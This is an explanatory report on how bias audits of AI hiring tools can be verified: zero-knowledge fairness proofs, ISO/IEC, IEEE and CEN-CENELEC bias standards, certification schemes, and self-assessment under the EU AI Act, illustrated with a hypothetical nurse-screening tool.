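*FairZK* (2025) reduces the computation needed by measuring fairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs, rather than from individual applicants. Suppose, for example, that Larkfield gives ten points for each year of experience and deducts 20 for a career break. Men and women both average five years of experience, but 10% of the men and 40% of the women have had a break. The average score is 50 − 2 = 48 for men and 50 − 8 = 42 for women. The scoring rule and these averages are enough to calculate the six-point gap without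 running the model on each applicant.

Neural networks do not simply add up their inputs, so averages alone do not determine the result. *FairZK* can calculate, inside a proof, the spectral norm of a matrix, the most that the matrix can magnify a difference between two inputs. Quantities like this make it possible to calculate an upper limit on how differently a network treats two groups. The actual difference may be far below this limit, so a fair model might still fail to get a reassuring proof.

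The system produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The paper describes this as the first proof of its kind for a model that large. Many screening models that work from a table of applicants' details are much smaller, so proving time need not rule out proofs for them. IBM's Granite 3 8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 8 billion parameters, roughly 170 times as many as the model tested. If proving time rose in proportion, a proof would take about 16 hours, and the method might not work on that type of model.

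*FairProof* (2024) instead issues a certificate for each query. When a nurse applies, the certificate would give the model's local individual fairness around her application, a measure of whether the model treats similar people alike. She could check the certificate without seeing the model. But it would not reveal a low impact ratio. If Larkfield rejected everyone with a career break, it would treat similar applicants alike and still reject more women than men.

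### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the data that goes into it. A proof of the ratios in the Harver audit would not have filled the gaps in its records of applicants' race. If the vendor sees the test applicants before it commits to a model, it can train one that passes on those applicants and behaves differently on others. An auditor should therefore reveal the test applicants only after the vendor has published its commitment. With a method like *FairZK*, someone also has to check that the summary information describes real applicants.

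A proof also cannot establish that the measure is the right one. In the earlier example of a misleading median, the vendor could truthfully prove the ratio of 0.92 without disclosing the ratio of 0.54 among the highest-scoring applicants.

The vendor might also prove one model fair and use another. *FairProof* requires the certificates to refer to the same committed model, so customers can check that they are all dealing with one version. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* protects the record of the model's use by having each client give the verifier a commitment to its query, so the company cannot alter the recorded queries before the audit.

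For Larkfield, this second method would be a real improvement on a table the vendor prepared alone. But it would still depend on the hospital sending every application through the system and on applicants reporting their sex and race correctly.

Cryptographic proofs let an auditor verify results from a model that the vendor will not show. But disputes about bias audits have mostly been about which records and measures to use, and a proof does not check whether those choices were sound. An auditor who can read the code also learns things that a proof would not reveal, such as how the software fills in missing information.

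### Conclusions a reader can draw

| Assurance | What a reader may conclude | What still needs an outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Model card, system card or datasheet | The company says it ran these tests and got these results | Whether the results are correct, whether the company left out worse ones, and whether the tests suit the product's actual use |
| Toolkit report | The software produced these figures from the files and settings the user chose | Where the files came from, whether the measures are suitable, and whether the checklist answers are true |
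| Cryptographic proof | The committed model meets the stated measure on the stated data or summary information | Whether the data represents real applicants, whether the measure is the right one, and whether the employer uses the committed model |

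## Standards that propose procedures

Even with a testing toolkit or a cryptographic proof, someone must still decide which groups to compare, which measure to use and how large a gap is acceptable. Several standards bodies have written procedures for making those decisions. An auditor can adopt one of these procedures as audit criteria, and a customer can more easily compare two audits that used the same one.

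*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AI standards, which define what systems or vendors must do, from AI audit standards, which define how to audit them. Nearly all the published documents on bias define what companies that build or use AI should do, so an auditor has to work out what evidence would show that a company did it.

### The documents and their status

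The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write AI standards. IEEE is a professional association of engineers. The European organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act treats hiring tools as high-risk. CEN and CENELEC drafts carry the prefix "prEN" until they become European standards.

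| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 | Fairness measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Bias in AI systems | Technical report, 2021 | Describes several |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Treating unwanted bias | Technical specification, 2024 | Relies on TR 24027 |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Transparency | International standard, 2025 | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Explainability | Technical specification, 2025 | None |
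| ISO/IEC 19795-10 | Demographic differences in biometric systems | International standard, 2024 | Error rates for each group |
| IEEE 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Standard, approved 2021, published 2022 | None |
| IEEE 7003 | Algorithmic bias | Standard, approved December 2024, published January 2025 | Organisation chooses |
| NIST SP 1270 | Identifying and managing bias | Voluntary guidance, 2022 | Requires none |
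| prEN 18283 | Managing bias under the AI Act | Draft, open for comment since October 2026 | Company chooses and justifies |

None of them sets a minimum impact ratio or any other pass mark for bias.

A technical report only gives information. ISO and IEC use a technical specification when they consider a subject too immature for a full standard. CEN and CENELEC have adopted both the technical report TR 24027 and the technical specification TS 12791, but the article *Standardised bias?* points out that neither is a standard.

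### How experts write a standard

At ISO and IEC, national standards bodies vote on whether to start a project and nominate experts to a working group. ISO/IEC's *Identification and treatment of bias in AI by healthcare organizations* (2025), a proposed specification, was at this first vote in December 2025. The experts then write successive drafts, and the national bodies comment on them. A draft international standard is approved if at least two thirds of the participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

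A working group of individuals developed IEEE's bias standard. A separate group of volunteers votes on an IEEE draft, and at least 75% must approve it.

In May 2023, the European Commission asked for standards for the AI Act. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, divides the drafting among its working groups. The Commission checks each draft before the public sees it, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). Adam Leon Smith explains in *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* that national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote and comment. Seventeen partner and liaison organisations can also comment, including ETUC, the consumer organisation ANEC and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. JTC 21 then works through the comments.

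If the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. Following it is voluntary, but companies that do are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

### What the ISO and IEC documents tell an auditor

TR 24027 is mainly a reference book. According to Adam Leon Smith's *Operationalising AI bias standards* (2023), it defines 23 types of bias and describes ways to assess and treat them. Its contents page (ISO/IEC, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making*, 2021) lists human biases, such as automation bias, where people trust software too readily, separately from biases in data. An auditor of Larkfield could use the list to check whether the vendor had overlooked an obvious source of bias.

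The report also describes several fairness measures:

- demographic parity: the tool selects the same share of each group
- equality of opportunity: it selects the same share of the suitable people in each group
- predictive equality: it selects the same share of the unsuitable people in each group
- equalised odds: it satisfies both equality of opportunity and predictive equality.

In the earlier example, Larkfield satisfied equalised odds but failed demographic parity, so readers learn little from an audit report that cites TR 24027 without naming the fairness measure used.

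TS 12791 is closer to a procedure and follows a system through its life. ISO/IEC (2024) places several tasks before model design: identifying the people affected, examining data sources, and setting acceptance criteria. The developer then tests the data, tests the model by running it, and continues checking after release. The specification also lists techniques for reducing bias, which ISO/IEC divides into changes to the data and changes to the training.

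An auditor could ask Larkfield's vendor for acceptance criteria dated before the test results. If the vendor chose an acceptable ratio of 0.75 the day after measuring 0.76, the criterion would be worthless. TS 12791 covers only classification and regression models, which sort people into categories or predict a number. It would apply to Larkfield's scores, but not to a chatbot that interviews applicants and writes a free-text assessment.

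ISO/IEC 12792 gives companies a common structure for disclosing information about an AI system, with separate levels for its context, the whole system, the model and the data. An auditor could use it as a checklist for Larkfield's documents. However, a vendor could disclose everything on the list and still have a biased product.

TS 6254 describes why different people want explanations of AI systems and the methods for providing them, but it does not specify which method an auditor should trust. Verma and colleagues report that the AI Act gives no specific rules or techniques for explainability in audits.

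### The biometric standard

ISO/IEC 19795-10 is the most mathematical document in the table. It covers how to estimate and report differences in the performance of biometric systems, such as face recognition, between demographic groups. A tester calculates two error rates for each group at the same matching threshold:

false match rate = pairs of different people the system matches ÷ pairs of different people compared

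false non-match rate = pairs from the same person the system fails to match ÷ pairs from the same person compared

A tester also needs a way to summarise the differences when there are many groups. NIST publishes one such figure for the face recognition products it tests:

inequity ratio = highest group's false match rate ÷ geometric mean of all groups' false match rates

The geometric mean of four rates is the fourth root of their product. Suppose a product makes 10, 20, 40 and 80 false matches per 100,000 comparisons in four groups. The geometric mean is about 28, so the ratio of the highest rate to the mean is 80 ÷ 28, or about 2.8. Dividing the highest rate by the lowest would give 8, but that figure can be very unstable if the group with the lowest rate has only one or two errors.

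Face recognition suits a measurement standard because the tester knows whether two photographs show the same person. Nobody knows for certain which rejected applicants for a nursing job would have been good at it, so hiring has no error rate as dependable. Even in biometrics, the buyer has to decide whether a ratio of 2.8 is acceptable.

### What IEEE 7003 requires

IEEE 7003 is the most complete published procedure devoted to bias. It covers a system from initial design to decommissioning. It took seven years to write, according to Horizon's *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, and IEEE (2025) offers it for free.

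The central requirement is a "bias profile", which DLA Piper (2025) describes as a record of all considerations about bias throughout the system's life. The organisation adds to it at each stage of the work:

1. It identifies the stakeholders, both the people who influence the system and the people it affects.
2. It examines whether the data represent those people well enough.
3. It assesses the risks of bias and their likely effects.
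4. It evaluates the system, using stated criteria to choose the validation data.
5. It keeps monitoring the system and revises the profile when the data or the use changes.

The standard also requires the organisation to tell users the system's application boundaries, which are the limits within which the organisation has designed and validated it. The organisation should also manage users' expectations so that they do not misread the output, for example by mistaking a correlation for a cause.

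IEEE distinguishes productive bias, which guides a system's recommendations, from harmful bias, which contributes to systemic inequality. Larkfield's preference for nurses with a current licence is productive. But its vendor could also call a deduction for career breaks productive, arguing that hospitals want recent experience. The profile at least gives an auditor a written claim to test, for example by checking whether nurses who have had a break perform worse.

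An early scope for the project, reproduced in StandICT.eu's *IEEE*, included helping users "certify how they worked" to address bias. IEEE's current description includes only helping users address bias, and IEEE runs a separate certification scheme called CertifAIEd.

### Auditing Larkfield under IEEE 7003

Suppose Larkfield has a valid New York audit with every impact ratio above 0.8, and the hospital then hires a second auditor to examine the tool against IEEE 7003. The second auditor would do several things that Local Law 144 does not require.

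The auditor starts with the bias profile, which records that the vendor introduced the deduction for career breaks after one client complained about nurses who were out of practice. Nobody had considered parental leave. The auditor reports this as a gap, even though the ratio for women is above 0.8.

The next item is the vendor's list of stakeholders, which includes hospitals, recruiters and applicants in general but does not mention disabled applicants or nurses who trained abroad. New York's audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so the first auditor was not required to examine either group.

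The auditor then compares the vendor's validation data with the hospital's applicants. Nurses who trained abroad account for 20% of applicants but only 40 of the 1,000 résumés in the validation data, or 4%. With so few résumés, an estimate of their selection rate could easily be wrong by 15 percentage points in either direction. The auditor recommends a larger sample before anyone concludes that the tool treats these nurses fairly.

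The vendor validated Larkfield for registered nurses, but the hospital has started using it for health care assistants, who do not need a licence. This use is outside the stated boundaries. The auditor also finds that some recruiters read a score of 80 as an 80% chance that the applicant will do the job well, although the score only ranks résumés. The vendor needs to correct this misreading in its instructions.

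Finally, the auditor checks whether the vendor has repeated its tests since the hospital changed its application form in June. The new form asks for the date of an applicant's last job. This lets the software detect career breaks more easily, so the vendor's earlier results may no longer apply.

The hospital would learn much more about the causes of bias from these findings than from a table of ratios. But in New York the law requires an independent audit, and the employer has to publish the figures. A vendor following IEEE 7003 chooses its own fairness measure and acceptable gap. The hospital would do best to commission both kinds of work, and to have the second auditor recalculate the ratios for nurses alone.

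### IEEE 7001 and the work at NIST

IEEE 7001 measures how transparent an autonomous system is to different groups of people, including its users, the general public and accident investigators. For each group, it defines levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, users receive accessible information on how the system works. At level 3, they can ask it to explain what it has just done, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in another situation.

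An auditor can check the transparency levels in IEEE 7001 directly, which is harder with a vague promise of transparency. But the levels concern whether an explanation is available, and a language model's explanation can omit the influence of race or sex. A high level is therefore weak evidence that a system is unbiased.

NIST's Special Publication 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts bias into systemic, statistical and human forms. All three could affect Larkfield. Hospitals may have promoted fewer Black nurses in the past, the training data may contain too few men, and recruiters may trust high scores too much. The publication recommends attention to datasets, testing and human factors, but it was a step towards a standard and does not provide a test that a product can pass.

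NIST's later guidance concentrates more on testing. The playbook for its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations regularly check whether their measures are still appropriate, because NIST expects the data, the model and the setting to change. In 2024 NIST started a programme called ARIA, which combines tests of a model with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave and trials with ordinary users. In 2025 it published an outline for a standard on testing and evaluation, intended as a starting point for standards bodies.

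The trials with users are the most useful addition for a bias auditor. Larkfield's scores might be similar for men and women while recruiters overrule women's high scores. Only a test that includes the recruiters would detect this.

### The European draft on bias

A JTC 21 working group on engineering is writing prEN 18283, *Artificial Intelligence – Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists a November 2026 edition of the draft. A 12-week enquiry that began in October would end around January 2027, so the text may still change.

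Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, describes what the current draft would require of a provider, the company that develops a system. It must:

1. identify the groups at risk, starting with the characteristics listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, race, disability and age
2. choose a measure for each risk and justify the choice
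3. fix its error tolerances before testing
4. test the data and the system's output
5. record all this in a bias profile, which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

The draft only recommends testing real-world outcomes. For Larkfield, the provider would have to test the scores but not who eventually got an interview.

The draft also requires a provider to show that its system is acceptable, even when there is little evidence, whereas the default in an ordinary significance test is to assume no difference unless there is strong enough evidence of one. One way to apply this to Larkfield would be to set a tolerance of 15 percentage points and require the whole margin of error to fall within it.

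| | 100 men and 100 women | 1,000 men and 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 0.50 and 0.40 | 0.50 and 0.40 |
| Likely range of the gap, in points | −4 to 24 | 6 to 14 |
| Ordinary test for chance | Not significant | Significant |
| Tolerance of 15 points | Not shown to be acceptable | Acceptable |

The two methods give opposite results in both columns. Under the ordinary test, a vendor benefits from having few records, because small samples rarely produce a significant gap. The draft's approach would give the vendor a reason to collect more, which is an improvement on current practice. However, the provider chooses the tolerance, and a tolerance of 15 points allows an impact ratio as low as 0.70 when the tool selects half of the men.

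Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* outlines the draft on datasets as of June 2025. That draft covers whether the test data are independent, but leaves the removal of bias from data and labels to the bias draft. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the German enquiry on prEN 18228, the risk management draft, as running from 11 September to 11 November. Only the quality management standard, EN 18286, has completed the process. On 14 October it became the first AI Act standard cited in the Official Journal.

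### Who writes the rules

Companies have an interest in how these standards turn out, and they can afford to send staff to years of meetings. Standards bodies do not usually pay the experts, so a charity or a small audit firm has to cover its own costs. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. It later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced".

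The complaint was also about secrecy. In a letter of May 2026, the European Ombudsman noted the concern that the public could not see JTC 21's agendas, minutes or membership. The Commission had told the group that it was not responsible for the process or its outcomes. The Ombudsman found this difficult to reconcile with recent court rulings that treat harmonised standards as part of EU law.

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). But she asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, 2026, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*). The Commission has separately proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the 2012 regulation. Adach (2026) welcomed the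 proposal on behalf of the technology group OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

JTC 21 has tried to widen participation. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025), it has a task group on inclusiveness with co-chairs from ETUC and ANEC, and in March 2025 it published advice on good practice for its working groups. National bodies cast the votes, and people outside the committees can also comment on drafts. For example, BSI, the British standards body, lets them read and comment online on one of the draft standards for the AI Act.

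These measures are worthwhile but address only part of the complaint. A public enquiry takes place after the experts have settled the structure of a draft, and a liaison organisation can comment but cannot vote. Publishing the minutes and the members' employers would take little effort and would let outsiders see who argued for which wording.

### Whether a committee should decide what is fair

Even with a more balanced committee, fairness would remain partly a political question. Napolitano's example is Facebook's delivery of job advertisements. The campaign group Global Witness found that in France the platform showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time, and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time. Meta replied that its algorithms aim to reach the people most interested. French and Dutch equality bodies considered the system discriminatory. The two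 sides disagreed about whether predicted interest justifies the gap, which better statistics could not have settled.

The standards bodies have mostly left others to decide what is fair and how much risk is acceptable. Danish Standards states that its specification on AI bias helps readers make informed decisions in line with the law and their own values, but does not give guidance on what is fair. The risk management draft requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk, but does not specify the level. prEN 18283 acknowledges that a system cannot optimise every fairness measure at once, and lets the provider choose among them.

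This keeps engineers from making social policy, but it gives the choice to the company with the most to gain from a lenient one. DIN's summary of prEN 18283 says its subject includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Larkfield's vendor might not consider its deduction for career breaks unwanted. The duties to start from the groups in the Charter and to justify each measure limit this freedom.

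Napolitano's main objection is that only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile. A rejected nurse would have no right to know in advance which measure Larkfield's vendor had chosen or what gap it had accepted. Publishing that part of the profile would be a sensible remedy. It would let applicants, unions and researchers challenge a tolerance of 15 points without revealing how the model works. If lawmakers want the same minimum for every employer, they should write it into the law.

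### Standing audit boards

Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI audit standards board, modelled on bodies in accounting, aviation, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals, because they think AI changes too quickly for detailed standards to be suitable. The board would keep revising its rules and involve the public and the people AI systems harm, as well as the industry.

They argue that a standard written in advance cannot anticipate what a later system will do. For example, once image generators could produce readable text in their pictures, auditors had reason to check that text for biased language, which had previously been a concern only for language models. A fixed test also becomes less informative if developers know the questions or train on them. And because nobody has the authority to declare an old standard obsolete, inconsistent documents accumulate.

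The board would want auditors to examine a company's data, governance and monitoring as well as the finished product. Manheim and colleagues also propose that auditors report any bias they find in the training data, even if the company has since corrected it. They want any confidentiality agreement to be public, so that readers know what the auditor could not disclose. Northeastern University's contract with pymetrics met that last condition, because the researchers published its terms.

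Manheim and colleagues think an audit should establish the facts and leave regulators and lawmakers to decide what to require, so the board would not necessarily set a pass mark.

The argument about speed applies to some parts of bias audits more than others. Methods for testing language models change quickly, but the impact ratio has hardly changed since 1978, so a written rule on how to calculate it would not soon become obsolete. The most urgent disputes in hiring audits are about missing data, pooled records and unrealistic cut-offs, which a board could address without waiting for a new technology. A board would probably also act faster than the present system. IEEE took seven years to produce its standard, and the European draft is unfinished more than three years after the Commission requested it.

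But the industry could also come to control a permanent board. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that this has happened to standards and regulation in the pharmaceutical industry, and they want AI companies to take an active part in the new board. The board's independence would depend on who appointed and paid its members, much as an auditor's does.

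## Certification of systems and accreditation of certifiers

If Larkfield's vendor advertised a certificate, the hospital would need to know what the certifier had examined, and whether anyone had examined the certifier.

### The chain behind a certificate

A standards body writes the requirements. A certification body, usually a private company that the applicant pays, checks whether an organisation or product meets them. An accreditation body checks the certification body, typically by reviewing its files and watching its staff carry out some audits. Most countries have one national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service.

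| Missing from the chain | Effect on a certificate for Larkfield |
|---|---|
| Published standard | The certifier makes up its own requirements, so the hospital cannot compare Larkfield with a certified competitor |
| Outside certifier | The hospital has only the vendor's word that it meets the standard |
| Accreditation | The certifier may know little about AI, and the vendor can shop around for a lenient one |
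| Any requirement in the standard about results for different groups | Everyone may do their job properly, and the hospital still learns nothing about bias |

Certifiers can usually operate without accreditation, and their certificates may look as official as those from accredited certifiers. Accreditation does not guarantee reliable audits. Pollution auditors in Gujarat were unreliable even though they had been recertified, and an accreditor who watches an audit of Larkfield's vendor does not recalculate the impact ratios.

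### Certifying an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. The standard requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI and the possible effects on people, choose suitable controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. The organisation may leave out controls from the standard's list if it explains why. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between. ISO writes the standard but does not issue certificates.

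For the first 19 months, certifiers of AI management systems had no international rules written specifically for this work. ISO/IEC published the first such rules, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). The standard adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers bodies that certify management systems of any kind (IEC, 2025). It mainly covers competence. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes AI management systems as a new certification market that needs specific criteria for certifiers' staff, and ISO argues that auditors need specialised knowledge of matters such as data quality and ethics. Accreditation bodies can use the standard as their own criteria (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006*, 2025). A hospital shown a certificate from 2024 should therefore ask whether the certifier has since been assessed against ISO/IEC 42006.

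Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, announced in June 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The month before, a federal judge in California had allowed older applicants to pursue a collective claim that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them because of age, which Workday denies. The certificate does not help settle that dispute, because a certifier working to ISO/IEC 42001 examines how a company manages its AI and does not have to measure how often a particular model recommends applicants over 40.

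Suppose Larkfield's vendor also has a certificate. The certifier would have looked for evidence that the vendor lists unfair rejection among its risks, tests for it and acts on the results. It could have issued the certificate without calculating an impact ratio, because the standard sets no minimum ratio.

The hospital should also read the scope printed on the certificate. It might cover only the division that makes the vendor's payroll software. Even if the scope includes Larkfield, the auditor may have spent most of the visit on other products, because certifiers work from samples. If the vendor updates Larkfield every month, the hospital could be using the thirtieth version since the certifier's first audit.

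### Certifying a system

IEEE CertifAIEd certifies a particular AI product. IEEE describes four steps:

1. The applicant and IEEE agree on the scope of the work, taking account of the system's complexity and impact.
2. An exercise called ethics profiling determines the system's ethical risks and which criteria are relevant.
3. An assessment compares the system with those criteria and the evidence they require.
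4. If the system conforms, it receives the certification mark.

The evidence goes into a document called the Case for Ethics, which argues that the system and its use are ethically sound. According to IEEE's guide for developers, an authorised certifier independently reviews the document, reports how far the system meets each criterion, and suggests improvements. Certified products go on a public register.

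The programme has separate criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias* (2022) sets out the bias criteria by analysing "drivers", which make it easier for an organisation to prevent harmful bias, and "inhibitors", which make it harder. For Larkfield, a driver might be a rule against releasing an update without testing it on résumés from nurses who trained abroad, and an inhibitor might be a sales bonus for releasing updates quickly.

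Under these criteria, the certifier examines the product more directly than under ISO/IEC 42001. But the criteria list good and bad influences on bias and don't measure the bias itself. The profiling step selects which criteria apply, so the hospital should check that the bias criteria were included. The certifier's report on each criterion would be much more informative than the mark.

Individual assessors can also use the CertifAIEd method and register their results under a licence. IEEE calls these assessments a bridge between an unaudited product and a certified one, but buyers could confuse them with certification.

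Wiener Stadtwerke, the City of Vienna's utilities group, received an early certificate. A certificate for a utility's software provides little evidence of how well the method would work on a hiring tool, where the people most at risk are applicants the employer never meets.

### A certificate based on demographic tests

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that promotes alternatives to passwords, certifies biometric products based on laboratory tests. It has one programme for components such as fingerprint sensors and another for face verification software, which compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. An employer might use such software to confirm a remote interviewee's identity.

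Both programmes assess performance by skin tone, age and gender, according to the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometric Certification FAQ*. Identity Week's *FIDO Alliance launches global certification program for biometric identity verification* reports that the face verification programme requires at least 10,000 tests for each product and checks whether fake images can fool it. Independent laboratories do the testing, and the vendor cannot substitute its own figures.

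The laboratories that test these systems are themselves accredited. Biometric Update's *BixeLab joins FIDO Face Verification program, certifies Aware* reports that BixeLab is one of only three laboratories in the world accredited to evaluate biometric systems under a NIST programme. Another laboratory, iBeta, has NIST accreditation to test against ISO/IEC 19795-10, the standard for demographic differences in biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta expands biometrics testing to demographic bias*. iBeta's testing has the most complete chain of assurance of the schemes described here, because the standard concerns differences between groups, an outside laboratory measures them, and a separate body, NIST, has accredited the laboratory.

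A large number of tests can make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose 400 volunteers make 25 attempts each, for a total of 10,000, and 40 of the volunteers have very dark skin. That group accounts for 1,000 attempts but only 40 faces. If the software fails to recognise two of these people every time and always recognises the rest, the group's failure rate is 5%. If the laboratory had recruited two other people instead, the rate might have been zero. A buyer should ask how many people are in each group.

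A face verification certificate also does not cover software that searches for a face among thousands of others, as police systems do. No similar test exists for a résumé screener, because nobody knows the right answer for each applicant.

### Certifying people

Some credentials are for individual auditors. ForHumanity, the non-profit organisation whose definition of independence BABL AI uses, trains and examines people as ForHumanity Certified Auditors. It has written audit criteria for particular laws, including Local Law 144, and candidates qualify for particular sets of criteria, so the credential is more specific than a general qualification in AI ethics. But ForHumanity writes the criteria, teaches them and sets the examination, so a candidate could know the criteria thoroughly without learning their weaknesses.

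ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit credential in 2025. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification, such as ISACA's own CISA or a public accountant's licence. The examination covers AI governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and audit tools and techniques.

IEEE's professional credential has a lower entry requirement, at least a year's experience of using AI at work. IEEE says candidates train in transparency, accountability, privacy and bias, and then take an examination.

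For Larkfield, ISACA's entry requirement is the most reassuring of these, since many of the problems in New York's audits came from poor evidence rather than from ignorance of AI. But none of the three credentials makes an auditor independent. A certified auditor could work for Larkfield's vendor and audit that vendor's own product, and the credential would still be valid.

### Who assesses a system under the EU AI Act

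Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the company that developed it, called the provider, must check that it meets the AI Act's requirements. This check, called a conformity assessment, does not require an outside inspection for hiring tools.

| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, essential services and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of the Act's Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
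| Biometric systems in point 1, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems in point 1 | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires | 2 August 2028 |

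The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page of its guide to the Act, sets out the routes, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the dates. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public authority assesses it in place of the notified body.

The biometric category covers remote identification, sorting people by characteristics such as ethnicity, and recognising emotions. It excludes software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be. The face verification products that FIDO certifies therefore generally fall outside it, so the Act does not require an outside assessor for the biometric products with the best-developed voluntary tests.

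Larkfield's vendor would assess itself by a procedure called internal control. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the text. The provider must verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, examine its technical documentation to see whether the product meets the requirements, and verify that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. *EU AI Act conformity assessment* points out that the quality management system, documentation and monitoring plan must be in place before the assessment, which only establishes whether they exist.

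The provider then puts a CE mark on the product. The hospital cannot infer from the mark alone that an outside body approved the product, but if a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number appears next to the mark. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a substitute for a notified body's assessment, because the standard is not harmonised under the Act and certification to it gives no presumption of conformity.

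The vendor could not choose to have Larkfield formally assessed by a notified body. States designate these bodies for particular types of system, using a list of codes that the European Union added to the Act in 2026. The only Annex III systems on the list are the three kinds of biometric system. The vendor could still pay for a voluntary audit, but the result would have no special status under the Act.

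The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other self-assessed uses without a new law, after considering how well internal control protects people and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Until then, outside scrutiny comes mainly after the product is on sale. For example, an equality body that needs a provider's documentation for its work can obtain it through the authority that supervises the market.

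A system needs a new assessment if the provider substantially modifies it. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. If Larkfield learned from the hospital's hiring decisions, as the vendor had planned, it could develop a new bias without triggering another assessment. The vendor would have to find the problem through its own monitoring.

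### The delay and the products it exempts

The requirements for hiring tools were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union published the postponement on 24 July. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and that national governments had been slow to set up authorities and assessment arrangements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

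Some products will stay outside the requirements for longer. If the vendor sells the first copy of a Larkfield version in November 2027, it can keep selling that version indefinitely without a conformity assessment, unless it significantly changes the design. The exemption depends on when the first copy was sold, so a hospital that buys the same version in 2029 would also get an unassessed product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

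This gives vendors a reason to launch early. It could also discourage them from fixing a biased product, because a redesign to reduce a disparity might be significant enough to end the exemption. The European Union could avoid this by stating that changes made solely to reduce bias do not end the exemption, though vendors might then describe other changes as bias reduction.

### Access to data on ethnicity and disability

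An employer in the EU, unlike one in New York, may have no lawful way to use the data an auditor needs to calculate an impact ratio, because EU data protection law gives special protection to information about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act let the developers and users of any AI system process such data to detect and correct bias, where this is strictly necessary. Previously the Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems.

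However, the condition that the data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties" could obstruct independent audits. Read literally, it prevents a hospital that relies on the new rule from giving an outside auditor a table of applicants' ethnicity. The auditor might instead obtain applicants' consent or watch the hospital run the calculation. A cryptographic proof is another option.

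Two other conditions affect audit quality. The hospital must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be good enough, and it must delete the protected data once it has corrected the bias. Deletion protects applicants but makes it harder for another auditor to repeat the calculation a year later.

### The shortage of notified bodies

A notified body needs approval from a national authority, which then informs the Commission and the other member states. Only bodies designated in this way may carry out outside assessments under the AI Act, according to *Notification* by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur. An applicant submits an accreditation certificate "where one exists", according to Springlex's *Article 29 Application of a conformity assessment body for notification* (2024). Accreditation is therefore the normal evidence of competence but is not required, and a state can assess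 an applicant in another way.

Designation under the AI Act has been slow. *Notified bodies highlight issue that could 'massively hinder' AI regulation* (Taylor, 2025) reported a warning from Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, that there might be too few organisations to review AI products. After the EU's institutions agreed on the delay, Team-NB noted in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that designation could not start until the EU and national governments had adopted further rules, which might happen in early 2027. The Commission must publish a list of designated bodies and keep it up to date (European Commission, *Article 35*), so buyers will be able to check any company that claims the status.

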